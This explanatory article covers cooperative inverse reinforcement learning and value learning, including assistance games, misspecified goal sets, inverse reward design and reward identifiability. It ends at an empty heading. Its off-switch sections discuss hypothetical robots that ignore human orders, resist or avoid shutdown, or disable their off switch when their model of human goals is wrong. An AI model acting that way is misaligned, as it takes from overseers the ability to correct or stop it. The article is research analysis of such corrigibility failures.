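# Why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and related value-learning methods are hard to put into practice

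## What value learning asks a machine to do

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build machines that use people's behaviour to infer what they want, and act on that inference while staying uncertain about it. Researchers pursue it because people are bad at writing goals down. In a standard textbook example, a robot vacuum cleaner earns a reward whenever it cleans up dirt, so it scores highest by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again, indefinitely.

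*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used that example to introduce what is now the best-known framework in the field. It treats the person and the machine as two players who earn the same reward, although only the person knows at the start what that reward is. The paper proves that finding the best joint behaviour reduces to a well-studied type of planning problem, and that the machine loses nothing by condensing everything it has seen of the person into a probability distribution over possible goals.

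The experiments stayed small for years. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier trials used small two-dimensional grid worlds, around ten possible goals or fewer, and tasks such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Its own trial, in the game Minecraft, was far larger. Two earlier tests did allow more goals, though in both a program stood in for the person. The 2016 paper's simulations let the goal vary continuously along three or ten dimensions, and an office assistant from 2014 had 226 folders to choose from.

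### Rewards, policies and inference from behaviour

The mathematics starts from the *Markov decision process* (MDP), the usual model of acting step by step. Take someone making coffee in the morning. The *state* covers whatever matters about the kitchen at that moment, such as where the beans are and whether the pot is full. The person picks an *action*, say opening a cupboard, and *transition probabilities* determine what the kitchen looks like next. A *reward function* gives each step a number: a lot for a full cup, perhaps, and a small deduction for every minute spent. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Rewards that come later count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the value of following a policy from state s₀ is the expected sum

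V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

and the optimal policy is the one that makes this sum as large as possible. Researchers write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a now and acting optimally from then on.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set it out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), starts from observed, optimal behaviour and tries to recover the reward function behind it. For example, an observer who sees someone walk past the tea and grind coffee beans every morning should be able to infer that the person probably prefers coffee.

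People do not act optimally, so later work loosened the assumption. The common replacement, which Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts for his doctoral thesis, is a *Boltzmann-rational* person, who chooses better actions more often than worse ones:

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp( β · Q(s, a; θ) )

The *reward parameters*, θ (theta), are the unknown quantities that determine this person's reward function. The constant β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows their behaviour approaches optimal.

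The observer's inference depends heavily on β. Suppose the coffee is in the left cupboard and the tea in the right, the observer starts with even odds on which the person wants, and opening the correct cupboard is worth one unit more than opening the wrong one. If the person opens the left cupboard, the observer should put the probability that they want coffee at 73 per cent with β = 1, 95 per cent with β = 3, and 50 per cent with β = 0. The observed action is the same in each case, and the observer has to assume β beforehand.

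In the early and middle 2010s, some researchers hoped this kind of inference would accomplish a lot. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Lawrence Chan, who started as an intern at Berkeley in 2017, recalls that the naive version of the plan was to run IRL on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, to recover a reward function that represents human values, then train an AI to maximise that function. He adds that people saw many problems with the plan at the time.

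### Two problems with coffee

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified two flaws in the plan. The first is that a robot which adopts a person's reward function as its own will pursue the same things for itself. If it learns from someone's behaviour that they want coffee, for example, it will try to get coffee for itself rather than for them. The designer can easily repair this flaw by giving the robot one permanent objective, to maximise the *person's* reward. Anything the robot learns about coffee then only improves its estimate of what that objective requires.

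The second flaw is more fundamental. IRL assumes that the person does the task efficiently, as though nobody were watching, which makes for a poor lesson. Someone making a quick cup of coffee never shows the robot where the spare beans are, or what to do about a pot that has sat too long on the hotplate. A person who wanted the robot to learn would stop and explain these things. The robot might also ask about the button with the steam symbol on it, or make a few bad cups under supervision. Plain IRL allows none of this, because the machine only watches.

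### The assistance game

The 2016 paper therefore makes the machine a participant. A *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) game, which most later work calls an *assistance game*, has two players, a human and a robot (the robot need not have a body). Its full definition has these parts:

- a set S of world states;
- two sets of actions, one for the human and one for the robot;
- transition probabilities T, which give the chance of each next state from the present state and both players' actions;
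- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, belongs to this human;
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which pays both players the same amount for the state and their two actions;
- a prior distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ.

Play begins with a random draw of θ from the prior. Only the human sees θ. In each round, both players observe the state, choose actions, receive the same reward, and see each other's actions. The world then moves to its next state. The robot's policy may depend only on the states and actions it has observed, so the robot cannot use its reward to work out θ.

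The paper includes a toy game, small enough to work through by hand, in which a human and a robot take turns making office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below one third, one of each when it is in the middle third, and two paperclips when it is above that, and the robot starts out treating all values of θ as equally likely. If the human makes two staples, the robot can infer that θ is below one third, and the average over that range is one sixth. On that estimate, 90 staples are worth 75, the mixed batch is worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes staples. If the human had made one of each, the estimate would have been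 one half, and the robot would have chosen the mixed batch, worth 50, over 90 of either product, worth 45.

The robot's *belief* is its probability distribution over the values of θ. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying the old probability of each θ by the probability that a person with that θ would do what this person just did. The second probability has to come from a *human model*, an assumption about how people with given goals behave. The human model was the pair of cut-offs at one third and two thirds in the office game, and the Boltzmann formula in the kitchen.

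Making staples was also a *best response*, the policy that earns the most reward given a fixed policy for the other player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that plain IRL is a best response too when the human demonstrates the task exactly as an expert would with no robot around. The robot should then infer the rewards using IRL and act on its average estimate of them. They also prove that a human facing such a robot can sometimes do better by changing the demonstration to teach it.

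Planning is awkward because the robot cannot observe everything that matters. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is a planning problem in which part of the state is hidden, and the agent chooses actions both for their immediate reward and for the information they will reveal. Once the human's policy is fixed, an assistance game becomes a POMDP in which θ is hidden and the human's actions are evidence about it. The main theorem of the 2016 paper covers the harder case, in which both players are optimising. It shows that a planner can find the best pair of policies by solving a single POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, and that the robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ. This reduces the complexity exponentially compared with the general problem of two players with private information, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points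 out that planning over beliefs is still too slow to do while a robot is running.

### Where the idea came from

Assistants that must guess their user's goal predate the name CIRL. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) described one as a POMDP whose hidden state is the user's goal. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) named this class of problem the *hidden-goal MDP*. A longer article under the 2007 title (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) reported trials with 12 computer science graduate students at Oregon State University.

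In one trial, the students fetched wood, food or gold on a grid of 49 squares. They needed a door opened before each move, and the assistant tried to open the right doors for them. It cut the number of actions they had to take by 51 or 55 per cent, depending on which planning shortcut it used. Opening doors at random would have cut the number by 25 per cent, and an assistant that knew the goal would have cut it by 78 per cent. In a second trial, the students cooked from eight recipes in a simulated kitchen, and the assistant cut the number of actions by 54 or 64 per cent.

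The office assistant was the most realistic of the three. It guessed which of 226 folders a user wanted when opening or saving a file. On a log of 810 requests, it averaged 1.23 clicks, compared with 1.37 for an existing purpose-built predictor and 2.6 for the Windows default. However, the researchers tested it with a simulated user who always took the shortest route, and most real office workers would be harder to assist.

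Fern and colleagues modelled the user as part of the environment, whose habits the assistant had to learn. The 2016 paper made the user a second decision-maker with a reason to teach. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell wrote it at the University of California, Berkeley, where Russell led the founding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI that same year. Work on the framework has continued at Berkeley. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues published *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, which gave the first efficient learning algorithms with performance guarantees for a repeated version of the game, in which the person's preferences may change from round to round. They name computation and the coordination of two players who learn separately as two central challenges.

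### What designers hope to gain

The framework is appealing because certain kinds of good behaviour should follow from it without anyone programming them in. For example, the robot should ask a question when the answer would change what it does next and asking takes little effort, because asking then raises the expected reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that an assistance game removes the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's score depends on the person's true reward, which a false impression does not increase.

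The claim that a value-learning machine will defer to humans has the most mathematics behind it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its plan is worth +10 to the human and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting for a human who always judges correctly is worth 7 on average, because the human switches the robot off when the plan is bad, making the outcome worth 0 instead of −10. The theorem shows that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad.

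The result depends heavily on the human's judgement. If the human in this example decides correctly less than 70 per cent of the time, the robot does better by going ahead without asking. The paper illustrates this with a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. The robot also has less reason to defer as it learns. Once it is certain of the reward, it gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfectly rational human, and this holds even if it is certain of the wrong reward.

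A robot can also learn from corrections. When a person pushes a conventional robot's arm aside, the robot has no reason to revise its goal. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes how researchers came to interpret such a push as evidence about the reward function, along with demonstrations, comparisons between options, and the act of switching the robot off. A robot in an assistance game should treat all of these as evidence about θ and adjust.

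These deductions assume that the robot's list of possible goals includes the true one, that its model of the human is roughly accurate, and that its planner can handle the problem. Experiments would have to show how much of the behaviour remains when one of these assumptions fails.

### The method that companies deployed

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) was the method that reached the public. Developers start with a language model already trained on a large body of text and examples of good answers. People judge its outputs, for instance by marking which of two answers they prefer. Developers then train a second model to predict those judgements, and train the first to produce outputs that the second rates highly. According to Chan, RLHF had become the default by 2022. Chan calls it much cruder than CIRL because no human acts alongside the machine and nothing in the training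 represents people's uncertainty about their own preferences. Scott Emmons, a guest on episode 33 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2024), named ChatGPT and Meta's Llama as examples of systems trained with RLHF, and said that Anthropic used variants of it.

Laidlaw and colleagues make two criticisms of RLHF. Raters can be fooled, so training may reward an answer that only looks good. Raters also score single replies, so a model that asks what the user meant tends to lose out to one that guesses. Laidlaw and colleagues would like assistance games to replace RLHF in the later stages of training language models. Chan, who worked on assistance games himself, thinks they were "just too hard to directly apply to large models" and doubts that they were fruitful even as theory. The two positions partly overlap, since Laidlaw and colleagues also say that the field had largely dismissed assistance games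 for complex settings, but they disagree with Chan about whether the obstacles can be overcome.

### What a builder has to supply

To build a working system from the definition, a designer has to specify what its symbols stand for. Hadfield-Menell groups several of them under the name *population model*: the set Θ of possible goals, the prior over that set, and the human model that links each goal to behaviour. The theorems take all three as given. Fern and colleagues could list eight recipes and be sure that the student at the screen was cooking one of them. A designer of household robots has no complete list of possible goals, and a prior over an incomplete list gives zero probability to any goal missing from it.

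The system also needs data and a planner that can turn a belief into an action before it is too late to act. Hadfield-Menell notes that a machine with unlimited observations could learn how its environment works, but could not learn a person's goal without a further assumption about how goals and behaviour relate. That assumption is the human model, so more data does not correct a mistake in it.

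Finally, the system relies on assumptions about the human. The optimal pair of policies is the best that the human and the machine could do if they had agreed on everything beforehand, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program the human's policy. The game also assumes that the human knows θ. Chan's internship project began from the observation that people often do not. For example, it is hard to predict whether you will like durian until you have eaten some.

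## Choosing the set of possible human goals

A machine in an assistance game is uncertain about what the person wants, but only among the goals that its designers put into Θ. Bayes' rule makes this limit strict. After the person takes an action a, the machine's new probability for a goal θ is

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) · P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) · P(θ′)

where the sum runs over every goal θ′ in Θ. If a goal starts with a probability of zero, the top line is zero, and it stays zero whatever the person does and however long the machine watches.

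Suppose the designers of a kitchen robot included only coffee and tea as possible goals, with equal prior probability, but the person wants cocoa. Every morning the person opens the left cupboard and takes out the milk. The robot's human model gives this behaviour a probability of 0.2 if the person wants coffee and 0.05 if they want tea, so the robot multiplies its odds of coffee over tea by four each morning. A second robot has the same human model, but its designers also included cocoa. They gave it a prior probability of 1 per cent, split the rest evenly between coffee and tea, and gave the behaviour a probability of 0.8 if the person wants cocoa.

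| Mornings watched | First robot: probability of coffee | Second robot: probability of cocoa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 6% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 56% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 95% |

The first robot becomes almost certain that the person wants coffee, which is wrong. Someone who wanted coffee would behave this way five mornings in a row only about once in 3,000 times. That doesn't lower the robot's confidence, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidate goals with one another, and tea explains the behaviour even worse. More observation doesn't help either. Hadfield-Menell shows in his thesis that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about will, with some positive probability, keep making suboptimal choices indefinitely.

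### How designers build the set

The simplest method is to list the possible goals, as Fern and colleagues did with their eight recipes and 226 folders. Inference over a short list takes little computation. A list works well where the setting itself limits what anyone could want, as a file system does, but few settings are this limited.

Roboticists more often choose *features*, which are measurements such as the distance between a cup and a laptop, and let θ be the weights on them. The reward is θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a feature. Weights can express trade-offs that a list of goals can't, but somebody has to think of every feature beforehand, and the number of possible weight combinations grows quickly as features are added. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) used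 three features and let each weight be 0, 0.5 or 1, which left 19 candidates after duplicates were removed. The same grid over ten features would have 58,025.

A neural network can learn features from data, so nobody has to name them. But Bobu and colleagues point out that choosing among a richer set of candidate goals takes more data, and more varied data. They add that a richer set is more likely to contain a wrong goal that fits whatever the person does, which makes it harder to notice that the right goal is missing.

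Designers can also ask a language model to propose features from a description of the task, or write the goals themselves in ordinary language, as researchers have begun to do for chat assistants. This is quick and draws on broad knowledge of what people usually care about, but it is less likely to identify a wish specific to one household.

### Noticing that no candidate fits

Since no method guarantees a complete set, Bobu and colleagues tried to make a robot detect when the set leaves out what the person cares about. The robot estimates β, the reliability constant in the Boltzmann formula, together with θ instead of taking β as given. When some θ explains the person's behaviour well, the robot's belief concentrates on that θ and a high β. When the person cares about something outside Θ, their behaviour looks nearly random under every θ, and the belief spreads over all the candidates at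 the lowest values of β. The robot can then stop and ask, or disregard the input.

To test this, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's three features were the efficiency of the movement, the distance to the table and the distance to the laptop. When people tried to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the right θ with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, it correctly had low confidence in every θ.

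The method failed when the researchers changed the starting position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot inferred from them, with high confidence, that the person was worried about the laptop. The same problem arises in the cocoa example if the cocoa is next to the coffee. More varied demonstrations would help, since some of the other paths ignored the laptop and kept the robot's overall confidence down.

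A second version of the method handles corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it is moving. The full calculation is too slow for this, so the robot compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed its features by the same amount. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes more or less straight down. Someone trying to turn a tilted cup upright may also lower it a little by accident, but that push is a very inefficient way to lower a cup, so the robot estimates a low β and learns little from it. In tests with 12 more people, β was significantly higher for corrections to features the robot had (p = 0.0017).

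Finally, a third group of 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The robot learned from their corrections with both the new method and an ordinary one that treats every push as informative. In the half of the tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, the new method left its path significantly closer to the desired one (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the two methods performed alike (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but were no more likely to say that the robot had done the task as they wanted (p = 0.348).

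That last result is expected, because the method keeps a robot from learning the wrong goal but can't supply the right one. A robot with no feature for tilt will keep tilting the cup. The method also can't distinguish a goal missing from the robot's set from a bad model of human behavior, since either can make a person look random.

### Asking about neglected features

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, addresses a milder version of the problem, in which the robot has the right feature but the person has taught it badly. The paper starts from the observation that people can't attend to everything at once. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may carry it past the laptop at widely varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or was distracted.

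Their robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which a program either optimized or ignored that feature. It then names the features that seem neglected, using a fixed sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations. The search covers every subset of the features, so each added feature doubles the computation. In simulations with four relevant and four irrelevant features, the researchers first had the language model GPT-5.2 remove the irrelevant ones.

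Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot either asked for more demonstrations without comment, showed what it had learned so far before asking, or named the neglected feature before asking. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by an average of 0.021 on a scale with a range of 1, while the other two conditions made it worse by 0.018 and 0.016. The differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small. The robot also always named the correct feature because the researchers had chosen it, so the study tested the explanation but not the detector, which was tested only in simulation.

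Asking for another demonstration gives more work to someone who has already struggled. A follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), has the robot show two possible movements and ask which is better. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Its questions then automatically target the neglected features. In simulation, this beat the standard method of choosing questions by 13 per cent after five questions, averaged over 20 set-ups, and by 30.8 per cent in the best single case.

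Another 12 people answered ten questions per task. The adjusted belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and using both worked better than either alone. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. In simulation, drawing people's attention to a single neglected feature helped for the first few questions but then began to hurt, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others.

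Both methods assume that the feature is already on the list. A robot can ask how much the laptop matters only if a person or a language model has added laptops to that list. The questions therefore address uncertainty within Θ, and Bobu and colleagues' warning signal is still needed for goals outside it.

### Treating a written goal as evidence

Designers leave things out of the goals they write by hand, too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly, along dirt paths where possible and avoiding grass. She tests it on lawns and paths. Her reward function doesn't cover lava, so when the robot later encounters some, it drives into it.

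*Inverse reward design* treats the reward function she wrote as a clue to what she wanted. The robot assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the places where she tests them:

P(written reward | θ) ∝ exp( β · V )

Here V is the value, according to the true θ, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the test environments. Those environments contained no lava, so a θ that penalises lava heavily predicts the written reward just as well as a θ that ignores it. Both remain plausible, so a robot that plans cautiously will go around the lava.

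The researchers tested this in a small grid world called Lavaland. In the easier versions, the robot had a ready-made indicator for lava. In the harder ones, it had only raw sensor readings, which followed a different pattern on each type of terrain, but it still avoided the lava. In another variation, some squares produced readings typical of grass on one sensor and of the target on another. A robot that took the written reward literally went to those squares, whereas the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified as one.

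This loosens the limit on Θ, but the set must still contain rewards that treat lava differently from dirt, which the raw readings made possible, and the robot must know where its designer tested it. The calculation also takes a lot of computing, because the robot must solve a planning problem for each alternative reward to work out what that reward would have led it to do. A robot that avoids whatever its designer never tested will presumably also avoid some harmless things.

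### The off switch when the model is wrong

An incomplete Θ matters most when people want to stop the machine. The off-switch theorem gives a formula for how much a robot gains by waiting for a rational human's approval. Let U be the value of the plan to the human, with 0 for being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that waiting beats the better of the other two options, acting at once and switching itself off, by

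Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

The first quantity is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. In the earlier example, they are 7 and 3, so Δ is 3. This incentive can vanish even when the robot is uncertain of the reward, because the second quantity is zero if every goal in Θ rates the plan as good.

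Designers can't make up for a poorly chosen set of goals by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. More uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from. They also concede that a robot with another way to learn about the human's preferences might disable its off switch, gather that information, and then decide what to do. They left the effects of a wrong model to future work.

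*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and the human, who knows which is true, gives the orders. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has put a wrong sign in the reward function, which makes the robot calculate that the risky action is worth +54 when θ = 1. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the human orders. In 5 per cent of all games this leads to a loss of 50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. No game is worth more than 2, so no strategy gives the human a positive average.

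Letting the human issue a shutdown command halfway through does not help, because the faulty robot calculates that continuing is better than stopping. Its set of θ values is complete and its prior over them is correct. The error is in what the values mean, so no amount of evidence about θ will reveal it. Carey adds that a wrong prior can cause the same failure.

If the designers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown command, the human can order the safe action, shut down any robot that disobeys, and earn 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the situations where the command works if it can. Rewarding the robot for being shut down is also unreliable. If the reward is large, even a working robot shuts down and accomplishes nothing. If it exactly offsets what the robot loses by being shut down, the outcome depends on whether avoiding the button slightly lowers or raises the robot's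 total reward.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues came closest to a defence in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), published a few months before Carey's paper. They agree that a wrong Θ can be disastrous, and give a small example with three actions that score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features. No weights make the middle action the single best choice, so the robot will never comply if the human orders it. More generally, they find that a robot with missing features obeys less than it should, while one with superfluous features obeys more and still does better than a robot that follows every order. Designers who are unsure which features to include should therefore include too many.

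Milli and colleagues also propose a check in which the robot follows orders for a trial period and compares them with its model's predictions. If the predictions were poor, the robot defers to the human from then on. Carey replies that an error can corrupt the check itself. For example, if a robot's program treats two different actions as one, the robot will score its predictions as perfect, end the trial period, and then always carry out the worse of the two actions.

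Carey constructed his games to make a point, so they don't show how often a real system would fail like this. They show that the off-switch theorem can't replace a working off switch, because the theorem depends on a correct model and people need the switch most when the model is wrong. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and thinks it quite feasible to build one into an assistance game. Nine years later, *The Veto Variable* (2026) still cites his objection as a limit on deference. It also discusses an idea it attributes to the researcher Paul Christiano, that training which rewards deferring and penalises resisting shutdown might make deference stable without relying on Θ. It is unsettled whether that deference would carry over to situations unlike those in training.

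### Whether people have a reward function at all

Everything so far assumes that a true θ exists and that the difficulty lies in including it in Θ. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) denies that a true θ exists, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A reward function puts every outcome on one numerical scale, so if Berlin is right, the function that an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist. A larger Θ won't help, because each candidate in it is another reward function, and the machine still cannot represent the possibility that the person has none.

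Spizzirri also argues that behaviour shows what people chose but not why, since the same choice might express a conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding. He adds that a widely used machine changes the world that its goals describe. In his example, users of an assistant trained to obtain consent come to trust it so much that they approve things they would once have refused. "Consent" then includes something that nobody had in mind when the designers encoded it.

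Engineers can respond to the first argument by keeping several objectives separate and rejecting only the options that are worse than another option on every objective. Spizzirri answers that the machine must still pick one of the remaining options, which takes a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a question to the human. But a person with conflicting values is in the same position and still manages to act. An assistant that asked about the hard cases and settled the easy ones itself might serve such a person quite well.

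The robot experiments can't settle this, because the researchers assigned the participants their goals. Bobu and colleagues showed people the correct movement before each task, and both MIT studies gave participants four objectives. Even so, one participant in Merker and colleagues' study of preference questions was unsure "how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without guidance. These two remarks are weak evidence that people work out some of their trade-offs only when they have to choose.

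An approximate reward function may be good enough in practice. Spizzirri largely agrees, accepting that a fixed specification is often adequate for a tool with a limited task and outside monitoring. A robotic arm that carries cups while its owner watches is one such tool. For more powerful systems, Hadfield-Menell gives a reason to doubt that a nearly correct goal leads to a nearly correct outcome. His thesis shows that, under general conditions, optimising any fixed but incomplete description of a person's preferences eventually leaves that person worse off by an arbitrarily large amount. This happens because resources are shared, so the machine can keep improving what the description includes by using up what the omitted things need.

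He proposes limiting the machine's impact on the world and revising its incentives as it works. Spizzirri agrees that revision is the right direction, but objects that the machine still optimises a fixed target between revisions. The harm an approximation can do then depends on how much the machine can change the world before someone corrects the machine.

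## How far behaviour reveals what a person wants

A robot may be unable to learn what a person wants even if the set Θ contains the person's true reward function, the human model describes exactly how the person acts on it, and the robot can observe the person indefinitely. This is because different reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour. Researchers call a reward function *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out.

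### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

The simplest reward that fits any behaviour is zero for everything, because every action is then optimal. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number also leaves an optimal person's choices unchanged, so someone who gets 10 from coffee and 5 from tea makes the same choices as someone who gets 2 and 1.

*Potential shaping* is less obvious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as follows. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

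R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The person receives extra reward on entering a state and has reward deducted on leaving it. After discounting by γ, the two amounts cancel, so every plan from a given starting point gains or loses the same total and the best plan does not change.

Skalse and Abate use an environment with three states, which could be home, a café and work. The person can go straight to work or stop at the café on the way. In the table, R₂ is R₁ after shaping with γ = 0.9, Φ(café) = 10, and Φ = 0 for home and work.

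| | Home to work | Home to café | Café to work | Total via café, γ = 0.9 | Total via café, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 5 | 0 | 6 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| R₂ | 5 | 9 | −4 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

Under R₁ the person gets nothing from the café but enjoys the walk from there to work. Under R₂ they love the café and dislike the walk. With γ = 0.9, the café route is worth 5.4 under both rewards and the direct route 5, so the person stops at the café. A Boltzmann-rational person would sometimes skip the café, but equally often under both rewards. The robot therefore can't tell which reward is true, however many mornings it watches.

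### When the ambiguity matters

A robot that only has to help in the environment where it learned doesn't need to identify the person's exact reward. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of positive rescaling, potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. They also prove that unlimited observation of a Boltzmann-rational person with a known β leaves no ambiguity beyond these changes, so the robot will rank every policy correctly in that environment.

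A perfectly rational person reveals less about their preferences than one who makes mistakes. Someone who always makes coffee never shows whether they prefer tea or cocoa. A Boltzmann-rational person occasionally makes the other two drinks, and more often makes whichever of them they prefer. Their behaviour also rules out a reward of zero for every drink, since they would then choose all the drinks equally often. If the observer knows β, it reveals the scale of their rewards too. Scale can matter to a robot that averages over several candidate rewards. If one candidate's values are a thousand times larger than the others', it can dominate the average even when the robot assigns it a low probability.

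The ambiguity becomes a practical problem when something changes. If the person grows slightly less patient and γ falls to 0.8, going straight to work becomes the best choice under R₁, since 4.8 is less than 5, while going to the café is still best under R₂. A robot that had learned R₂ when R₁ was true would now give bad advice. With more extreme shaping, a smaller change has the same effect. If Φ(café) = −100, the best choices under the two rewards differ when γ falls from 0.9 to 0.89.

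Two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one environment can lead to different behaviour if the effects of actions change. Skalse and Abate imagine a grid with a slippery floor, where someone who tries to step right lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each outcome, and another gives −1 for the straight step and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, stepping right scores 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

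Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee holds after such a change, even if the new environment differs from the old one in only one state. For any behaviour the robot has observed, some pair of rewards that fit it will be as far apart in the new environment as their measure allows. This shows that bad candidates exist, but a sensible learning method might not choose them. Few people would find the shaped reward with Φ(café) = −100 plausible, because it gives the person −90 for entering the café and 106 for leaving. Skalse and Abate add that if the true reward is probably simple, a robot that looks for simple rewards may do much better than the worst case.

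### Inferring the human model as well

So far the robot has known how the person turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when it must infer this too from the same behaviour. They describe a person as a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward into a policy and reflects the person's skill, habits and biases. The robot observes the policy π = p(R) and tries to infer both p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume it knows π perfectly, so further observation would give it no new information.

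Any reward function R is compatible with a person's policy π, because there is a planner that ignores R and produces π anyway. The robot therefore can't rule out any reward. Whatever it does, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest loss that any policy could have under any reward.

This is unsurprising, since the robot has made no assumptions. The usual way out of such problems is Occam's razor, a preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

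- the person wants nothing and follows π out of habit, so the reward is zero and the planner always produces π;
- the person wants to do exactly what they do, so the reward is 1 for each action in π and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward;
- the person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

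Each explanation predicts the person's behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann compare them by complexity, which they measure as the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Running the planner from the simplest possible explanation on its reward produces π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three explanations above. Each of the three is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest one possible.

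The true explanation of a person's behaviour is probably much longer than the simplest one that fits, because it has to include the details of human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An accurate model of how people turn preferences into choices would need to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

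Another false explanation reverses both the planner and the reward. If a planner p and a reward R fit the behaviour, so do −p and −R, where −p responds to any reward as p would to its negative. Suppose someone makes coffee every morning. They may like coffee and be good at getting what they like, or they may hate coffee and reliably choose what they hate. The second explanation adds only two minus signs, but a robot that acted on it would try to keep the person away from coffee. Watching the person in another kitchen wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same behaviour in every environment. In this respect the problem is worse than potential shaping, which a change of environment can expose.

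### What the theorem leaves open

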